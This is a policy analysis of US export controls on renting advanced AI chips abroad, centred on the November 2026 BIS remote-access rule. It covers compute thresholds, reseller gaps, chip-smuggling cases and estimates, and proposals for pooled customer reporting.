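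A provider could seek an exemption from the identity checks for itself, a type of account or a foreign reseller by showing that it followed good security practices against abuse. Some commenters opposed any exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose. Their objection is a good one for AI, because a well-run security team can detect an attack without knowing who is behind it, but a training run by a barred developer looks much like anyone else's.

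President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reseller checks and training reports. Trump's own 2021 order still provided a basis for checks on foreign customers who rent directly.

### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

The export rules on AI chips could not fill this gap, because the government had long held that renting out a computer abroad was not an export. Export law applied when someone shipped hardware, transferred software or made it available for download. A cloud customer receives no hardware or software, and instead sends data to a computer that stays where it is and gets back results.

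The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. It treated software in much the same way, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

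These opinions came years before anyone rented tens of thousands of GPUs to train a model. They became much more important once the United States began restricting chip sales to China in 2022. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this requirement was still in force.

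The rules restricted chip sales based on the buyer's parent company, but they didn't apply the same test to companies renting chips. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore couldn't buy the chips unless someone obtained a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

The first customer checks for remote users were conditions for selling chips. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, on condition that the recipient used "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. Applicants must describe those procedures to BIS. They must also list any intended remote users of infrastructure as a service who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who have their headquarters or ultimate parent there, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS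 Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Asking applicants to list remote end users, instead of just customers, is an improvement because a reseller is not normally the end user. But an applicant can list only the users it knows about, and it does so before the chips arrive. The data centre may gain quite different customers over the following years.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

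In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its control to remote access by making the legality of chip shipments depend on who will use the chips. It did not declare every cloud rental an export. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will supply a significant amount of compute to certain companies. BIS will decide applications case by case.

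The rule applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. It also applies to companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore covered, however many holding companies stand between them.

The rule applies to resold capacity because it covers "direct or indirect access". If a Malaysian data centre rents chips to a Singaporean reseller, which rents them to a Chinese developer, the data centre is providing indirect access. The rule does not need to define a reseller, and another resale does not change whether a licence is required.

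The licence requirement also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. Foreign manufacturers can't avoid it by building American chips into their own servers. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small proportion of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoided finding out. BIS also expects data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. These checks go further than the test for needing a licence. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a Singaporean developer that has no parent company,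 the data centre should find out about the investor but may not need a licence to serve the developer.

### The threshold in chips

The rule counts compute as significant if it exceeds 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

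TPP of an H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,824

H100s at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

Nvidia's newer B200 is roughly two and a half times as fast, so about 300 would reach the threshold. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts. Nvidia designed the GB300 to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. It performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. At that rate, only 200 chips would reach the threshold, and three standard racks of 72 would exceed it.

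This is far below the 10²⁶-operation threshold that Heim and Egan supported for customer checks. Running for a year at 40% of their peak, 760 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that threshold. The new threshold also applies to computing capacity, so a data centre's operator can tell whether it is near the limit without estimating how many operations a customer will perform.

The threshold is also low compared with an earlier US allowance for small chip purchases. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, would have exempted shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. BIS never enforced the scheme, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

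The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", so a company can't avoid it by counting each building separately. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. It advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and expects the threshold and how sites are counted together to be major subjects of public comment.

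BIS also leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer in a data centre or to all of them combined. Its explanation of the rule refers in some places to supplying "companies" and in others to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, they exceed the limit together but are far below it individually. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping compute for customers covered by the rule separate from everyone else's, which would make sense if BIS adds those customers together.

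BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them a smaller security threat. The exemption suggests that BIS meant the rule to cover more than training, since a company running an online shop isn't normally training a frontier model. In its explanation, BIS mentions both training and running advanced models.

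### Changes of use and existing customers

The rule still applies after a chip is delivered. If a data centre later starts supplying more than the threshold to covered companies, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. A neocloud that buys a second-hand cluster can therefore become responsible for who uses it.

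The new duty is a considerable improvement on the customer lists that Nvidia reportedly requires before allocating chips, because it lasts as long as the chips are in use. It also covers the Malaysian subsidiary, which could previously rent chips that it couldn't buy.

Data centres that were already supplying this much compute to such companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a neocloud that needs new chips every year, but much weaker for an operator that has stopped expanding.

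The more lenient guidance of May 2026 allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using, until further notice, chips that they might have received without the necessary licence. The November rule requires action from any existing data centre above the threshold, even one that received all its chips lawfully.

### Five more countries, with an exclusion for American companies

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will eventually use them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December 2026 to arrive, provided they meet certain conditions.

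Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this licence as long as someone files the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian neocloud ordering the same chips would have to apply for one and wait.

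The exclusion may increase the hyperscalers' share of compute in these countries. This could raise both the HHI and coverage, so the market might become less competitive and easier to oversee. The exclusion would help oversight less if the American companies sold much of that capacity to local resellers. It applies only to the licence for the destination, so an American company would still need a licence to supply Chinese-owned customers above the threshold, directly or through a reseller.

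### Who must act and who knows the customer

The rule covers indirect access, but this doesn't give a data centre any new way to see its resellers' customers. The company that must get a licence may not be the one with the information needed to know that a licence is required:

| | Duty under the rule | What it usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter | Get a licence if it has knowledge of the restricted use when it ships | The data centre, and any customers named in the order |
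| Data-centre owner or operator | Get a licence if use by the covered companies rises above the threshold | Its direct customers and how much each one uses |
| Reseller | Get a licence if it is a party making the transfer | Its own customers and how much each one uses |

The reseller's position is the least certain. It doesn't own or operate the data centre, so the rule would make it responsible for a licence only as an "other party making the transfer". A company that rents an entire cluster and hands it to a new tenant might fit that description fairly well, but a reseller that gives a customer a few GPUs for an afternoon fits it less obviously.

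Even careful resellers may not know that a data centre has crossed the threshold. Suppose a data centre rents 2,500 H100s to each of four resellers, none of them Chinese. Each reseller's customers include some Chinese companies, which together use 250 of its chips. If the threshold applies to all these companies together, the total is:

4 × 250 × 15,824 ≈ 15.8 million TPP

The data centre needs a licence, but each reseller sees only about 4 million TPP, a third of the limit. The operator sees all 10,000 chips and four non-Chinese customers. Nobody knows both the customers' nationalities and their total use unless the resellers report to the operator.

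When a reseller buys from many clouds, only the reseller can add up what one customer uses across all of them. Software that moves a customer's jobs between clouds might make the clouds' data centres "linked" in an everyday sense, but it would be odd to hold one owner responsible for what happens in a competitor's data centre.

The knowledge standard gives operators a reason to ask resellers about their customers. An operator that rented thousands of GPUs to an unfamiliar reseller and deliberately didn't ask would take a considerable legal risk. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes the rule as requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in the listed countries to identify their end users. The obvious way to do this is to write a reporting duty into the reseller's contract, much as the 2024 proposal would have required.

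But an operator that asks, unlike one that doesn't, may well lack knowledge in the legal sense if the reseller falsely claims to have no Chinese customers and nothing suggests otherwise. The Chinese customer would then still have the compute, even though the rule had worked as written. An operator could reduce this risk by inspecting resellers' records, but resellers have commercial reasons to resist, and each further resale adds another company that would have to agree.

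The 2024 proposal would have dealt with some of this more directly by setting a minimum standard for how resellers check identities, while "robust due diligence" leaves much more to each company's judgment. But the proposal relied entirely on American cloud companies, so unlike the new rule, it would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own chips.

The rules also have different purposes. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have learned of large training runs by any foreign developer using an American provider. The 2026 rule covers only companies linked to the listed places. A data centre may have to check all its customers to find those companies, but it doesn't have to report the others. The rule is therefore much better suited to denying compute to Chinese companies than to finding out who is training frontier models, which was Egan and Heim's aim.

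### The case for the rule and the objections to it

BIS describes the rule as a "logical extension" of its existing controls. The argument is that if a Chinese company needs American permission to buy a large number of advanced chips, it shouldn't be able to get the same computing power by renting them in another country. BIS is concerned that models trained or run on those chips could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms.

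The argument for treating renting like buying is strong if the aim is to limit how much computing a company can do. Heim and Egan objected that renting allows much finer control than selling. Case-by-case licences could preserve some of that control, provided BIS is willing to approve rentals that the supplier monitors. If BIS refuses nearly all such rentals, the rule will be close to the complete ban that Heim and Egan opposed.

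Supporters in Congress say the rule closes a gap in export controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it an important step and said China had exploited loopholes in the controls for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS has also warned countries that tolerate evasion to expect consequences such as import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. That threat could matter more to resellers than the licence requirement itself, because their own governments can inspect their records.

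Some of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior notice. Comments close on 19 January 2027, only about four weeks before the deadline for existing services.

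The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it didn't write. BIS will have to interpret terms such as "linked data centers" that other parts of the government drafted, though this is not a reason to think the policy is wrong.

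The law firm Morrison Foerster raises a more substantial objection, calling some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects "contestable". Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers before November 2026 can cite BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014. Wiley concludes in its alert that the new rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely reverse it.

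The commercial effects may already be large. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks put related loans on hold.

The total includes both business with Chinese companies that has stopped, as the government intended, and delays that are a cost of the policy, such as a Malaysian neocloud waiting for a licence to serve Malaysian customers. Some of the delayed business may resume once BIS starts granting licences. Two weeks of disruption are therefore a poor guide to the rule's eventual cost, though they do show that suppliers and lenders are taking it seriously.

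SemiAnalysis also suggests that Chinese laboratories may train their models in China and run them on rented chips abroad. The rule also covers running models, but that work is easier to split between data centres than a large training run is, so the threshold and the treatment of resellers would matter even more.

### Bills on remote access in Congress

Congress has been considering a more direct solution. New York Republican Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, arguing that rules for physical exports let China use American technology through the cloud. The House had passed the bill by the time BIS issued its own rule, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it.

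Senators have concentrated on other measures. Tang lists proposals to track chips, to let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China, and to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. These appear to be the three measures lawmakers want to add to the annual defence bill. Lawler's bill does not seem to be among them, although the AI Overwatch Act also deals with remote use.

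Lawler's bill would still be useful now that the November rule is in force. The rule depends on a shipment or transfer of chips, even when the government is worried about a customer logging in to chips that arrived years ago. BIS deals with this by treating certain changes of use as transfers. A law covering remote access itself would give the department stronger legal authority, especially over existing data centres, and a later administration couldn't repeal it as easily as BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

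Clearer authority would not by itself make resellers identify their customers. The department would still have to decide whether resellers need their own licences, what evidence is enough to establish a customer's ultimate parent, and whether resellers must tell the data centre how much compute their Chinese-owned customers use.

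## Whether the compute outside the largest firms is enough to escape the rules

A rule that covered only the five hyperscalers would leave out 29% of the world's AI compute. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so that share was about 5.8 million, enough for roughly 180 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

But most of the compute outside the largest firms was not for rent. A developer that the hyperscalers had refused could probably still have found enough for one run of 10²⁶ operations. It would have struggled to find ten times as much, which is closer to what the leading laboratories can now use.

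Chinese companies have also obtained, or allegedly obtained, American chips in ways that US policy tries to prevent. In several of these cases, physical chips went missing or crossed a border, which checks on cloud customers cannot stop.

### How many chips a large training run needs

Heim and Egan's example spread 10²⁶ operations over 60 days. A developer willing to wait 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, needs a third fewer chips. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

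chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000

The same run would need about 12,700 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which would draw around 26 megawatts if they use as much power as CoreWeave's. Large tenants have paid roughly $1.20 to $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, and at those prices the run would cost between $80 million and $310 million. CoreWeave's installed fleet of about 781,000 H100-equivalents could finish it in under four days if the whole fleet were available.

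The leading laboratories now have access to much larger sites. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX, could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and Amazon's Indiana campus about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Laboratories also use such sites to run finished models, so a training run may use fewer operations.

Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, and Epoch AI has had limited data on closed models since early 2025. Until then, the compute used in frontier runs grew four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. A run of 10²⁷ operations is therefore a reasonable but rough proxy for a near-frontier run in 2026.

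| Size of run (operations) | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Share of the 5.8 million | Who outside the five could host it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.006% | Most sellers that own chips |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.06% | Many neoclouds |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 0.6% | The larger neoclouds |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 5.5% | Probably only CoreWeave and xAI |

The last column is a judgement based on the size of each fleet at the end of 2025, and it does not account for existing tenants. It also leaves out Chinese owners, whose individual holdings are unknown.

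### How much of the remainder a new customer could rent

Chinese companies owned part of the remaining compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that they had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data in April 2026, and its median estimate of these brings the total to about 1.9 million. A Chinese developer may be able to use these chips, but they are little help to a customer elsewhere who has been refused compute.

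Other owners used their chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's two data centres in Memphis held about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Tesla had 120,000 for training. CoreWeave's largest customer, probably Microsoft, had access to roughly 600,000 more.

| | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Owned outside the five hyperscalers | 5.8 million |
| Less chips in China, including smuggled ones | −1.9 million |
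| Less xAI's and Tesla's own use | −0.7 million |
| Less CoreWeave's chips used by its largest customer | −0.6 million |
| Left over | 2.6 million |

Some of the 2.6 million were still in boxes. If the share in operation matched the worldwide share of 60% to 80%, between 1.6 and 2.1 million were running.

Nobody has published how many of those chips were unrented, but a developer would have needed 1.5% to 2% of them for a run of 10²⁶ operations and 15% to 20% for a run of 10²⁷. A customer with $300 million to spend could probably have found 2% free. Finding 20% free would have been far less likely, given that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

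The available chips also have to be together. If a hundred companies had 320 idle H100s each, the total would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but the developer would have to connect a hundred small clusters. Even CoreWeave had only about 220,000 installed H100-equivalents that its largest customer wasn't using. That was enough for nearly seven runs of 10²⁶ operations but not for one of 10²⁷, and other customers were already renting many of those chips.

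These figures will soon be out of date. If the world's compute triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, and the compute outside the largest firms keeps its share, that remainder will exceed 17 million H100-equivalents. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then need only 0.2% of it. But large tenants reserve much of the new capacity before it is built, as Microsoft did with Nebius and Nscale.

A refused customer could also pay a neocloud to build a new cluster. That would take months, and the neocloud would need chips from Nvidia, which reportedly asks neoclouds to name their customers before it allocates any.

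### Chinese developers that rent abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese developers had little need to evade checks, because they could lawfully rent advanced chips from data centres outside China. The practice drew more attention after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas.

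Reports cited by IAPS put China's rented compute at up to 670,000 H100-equivalents, enough to host about twenty runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, or two of 10²⁷. Even half that amount would make rental one of China's main sources of advanced compute.

The rules were weakest on rented compute, including resold capacity. The US government would have learned from customer checks which Chinese developers were renting, but providers would have had no legal reason to refuse them.

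ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't know how China is using compute without a know-your-customer or similar scheme. The August review suggests this is right, since officials would have had less to map if providers had already been reporting their Chinese customers.

The threshold in the November 2026 export rule, about 760 H100s, is a fortieth of the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule should therefore cover any large training run by a Chinese-headquartered company, as long as the data centre's operator knows who its customers are. Existing suppliers have until February 2027 to get a licence, so we can't yet tell how much of the rental business will stop.

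### The allegations about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data-centre company based in Singapore. US authorities suspect that it helped move advanced Nvidia chips to China, but no charges against it had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their account of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected the company in person, and the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

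The main public evidence is a gap between two counts of Megaspeed's chips. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the other 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, enough for three runs of 10²⁶ operations.

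A chip missing from an inventory could be in China, but it could also be in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody inspected. Epoch AI allows for this by including the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so refusing to sell to a customer itself may not stop every delivery. The later imports don't show that any chips went to China, but they cast doubt on how well a supplier can enforce its own ban.

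*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reports that Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November. Commerce also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that diversion had occurred. Anyone supplying these companies with goods covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which Commerce will normally refuse.

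Members of the US government disagree about whether it acted soon enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The Commerce and Justice Departments say Commerce's own monitoring started the case. Either way, more than a year passed between the inspection and the listing.

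If the allegations are true, the weak point was shipment, because the chips were sent elsewhere after a sale that looked legitimate. Requiring cloud companies to check their customers would have helped little, since Megaspeed was the cloud company that would have done the checking. Someone else has to check a provider under suspicion, such as its chip supplier or a government inspector.

A second weakness is that the Bureau of Industry and Security has to find and name each subsidiary of a listed company separately while it keeps its 50% ownership rule suspended.

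### The indictment over Nvidia servers

The largest smuggling case so far also concerns physical shipments. In 2026 the Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Prosecutors allege that they sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

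The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million of the servers reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that brokers diverted most of the buyer's servers there, so prosecutors appear to believe the total is much higher. Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The charges have not been proven in court.

If the $510 million of servers had the same mix of chips as the rest, they were equivalent to about 29,000 H100s. A developer that had all of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. The use of several brokers makes it less likely that one developer has them all, because the servers may have gone to many buyers.

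The weak points were again shipment and the failure to establish who the real customer was. Prosecutors say the buyer couldn't have stored or used as many servers as it was ordering. Asking where it planned to install them would have exposed the problem, but employees of the seller are among the accused, and a check does little good if the people responsible for it want the sale to go ahead.

The Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to this buyer long before the indictment became public, so the public record lags behind what investigators know. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, 17 people have been charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

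### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, almost all of them in 2024 and 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

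The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with reported cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false reports, chips that never reached China and cases that nobody discovered:

smuggled chips = chips in reported cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the 282,000 reported chips reached China and investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 564,000 (282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25), close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. The total would be 1.4 million if investigators had found only a tenth of all smuggling, and about 176,000 if they had found 80%.

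Nobody knows what share of smuggled chips is detected. Epoch AI's central estimate of about 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling. Two cases, Megaspeed and the Supermicro indictment, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the reported cases, or 89%, and neither has been proved.

The second method starts with the sellers of smuggled chips in China, who advertise fairly openly because reselling the chips is not illegal there. It multiplies the number of sellers by their average sales, then adds chips that bypass them:

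smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

For example, if 75 sellers each handled 1,600 chips in 2024, and 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, the total would be about 146,000 chips. Epoch AI considers 38 to 150 sellers plausible for 2024, and average sales per seller could be from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

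Epoch AI averages the two results, giving more weight to the reported cases. The combined range is narrower than the range from either method alone, which is reasonable if their errors are independent. But both methods may count some of the same chips, and both rely heavily on investigative journalism. If journalists have exaggerated or missed a large part of the trade, both methods could be wrong in the same direction.

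Other estimates are similar, though not fully independent. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI based much of its second method on that work. The analyst Aqib Zakaria also built on the CNAS work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

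The 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips could host twenty training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. But many were sold in small lots. In 2024, sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order for 2,000. A developer would have to combine 16 orders of 2,000 to get the 32,000 H100s needed for one such run. The newer cases involve much larger quantities, so the chips may be less scattered now.

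Customer checks by cloud companies outside China cannot cover any of these chips. Tracking chips and inspecting the companies that buy them would do more to stop this trade.

### Dividing a run among several providers

A developer that couldn't find 32,000 chips in one place, or didn't want one provider to see the whole project, might try to split the training run across several data centres or providers. But the chips in a training run have to exchange results repeatedly, and connections between distant data centres carry much less data than those inside one building. If the extra waiting slows the chips from 40% to 20% of their peak speed, the developer needs 64,000 of them instead of 32,000 to finish in the same time.

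Training across sites has become practical for companies that control the whole system. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train models together. Earlier that year the start-up Prime Intellect used computers around the world for the last stage of training INTELLECT-2, a fairly small model built on an existing one.

Given these two examples, an argument for oversight shouldn't assume that a large training run needs all its chips in one building. But neither example shows that a refused customer could train a frontier model across unrelated cloud companies. Microsoft designed its sites and the network between them for distributed training, and INTELLECT-2 needed far less compute than a frontier run.

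A developer that split a run of 10²⁷ operations to stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ at every provider would need at least eleven providers, each supplying about 29,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. Few companies outside the hyperscalers could supply that many at short notice, and such a large order would attract attention.

Pooled reporting could reveal a run split between providers. Heim and Egan proposed in 2023 that cloud companies share information about customers approaching the threshold, using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names that appear on more than one of their lists without revealing the others. If a customer had used 60% of the threshold at each of two providers, neither would see a violation, but their pooled data would show a total of 120%.

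The pool works only if it includes customers well below the threshold:

reporting level = threshold ÷ largest number of providers likely to share a run

To catch a run of 10²⁶ operations split among up to ten providers, each provider would have to report every customer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations. That much compute takes about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days and costs $8 million to $31 million. The lower threshold would cover far more customers than the original one but would still leave out most small businesses.

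Pooling would also require providers to identify the owners of each customer, because subsidiaries of one company may have different names. If a customer used a reseller, the pool would show the reseller's total unless the reseller took part. A pool of the five hyperscalers would miss all compute outside those firms. Sharing customer information among competitors could also raise antitrust problems, and Heim and Egan wanted to limit it. Sending the reports only to the government would reduce that risk.

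### What neoclouds find out about their customers

There is little public evidence on how well neoclouds check their customers, and most of it is indirect. Before November 2026, the law required fairly little of them. According to Epoch AI, they could generally rent to Chinese customers, subject to limits on how the compute was used and to screening against sanctions lists. Checking a customer's name against those lists might not reveal who owned the customer.

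The largest neoclouds should find identity checks easy because they have few customers. Two customers provided about 65% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026, though CoreWeave may know much less about who rents the chips from those customers.

Smaller neoclouds probably have more varied customers and fewer staff to check them. Nvidia reportedly demanded customer lists, which suggests that it didn't already have this information but doesn't show that the neoclouds lacked it. The Megaspeed inspection is also limited evidence, because Nvidia counted servers rather than the people using them.

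The new export rule requires due diligence, which gives neoclouds a much stronger reason to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that foreign companies involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List. Megaspeed's listing four days after the rule took effect probably made that warning more credible.

We could judge how good the checks are if regulators published audit results. The most useful figures would be the share of large customers whose ultimate parent the provider could name, and the number of customers it had refused. Regulators could also send test customers with incomplete or suspicious details and record which providers accepted them.

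### Smaller training runs and everyday use

The displacement argument is much stronger for smaller projects. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 320 H100s for 90 days, which most sellers with their own chips could supply. If a government lowered its threshold to that level, it would have to supervise a large part of the industry, and a refused customer would still have many alternatives abroad.

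Running a finished model often takes even less compute, and one server with eight GPUs can run many open-weight models. Checks at the largest providers could make it harder to use AI for fraud or cyberattacks through those providers, but they wouldn't make the compute scarce.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability over time. If they halve it every year, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take an eighth as much compute in 2029, or about 4,000 H100s running for 90 days. Many neoclouds already have that many chips, so by then a developer that had been refused compute would have a much wider choice of providers.
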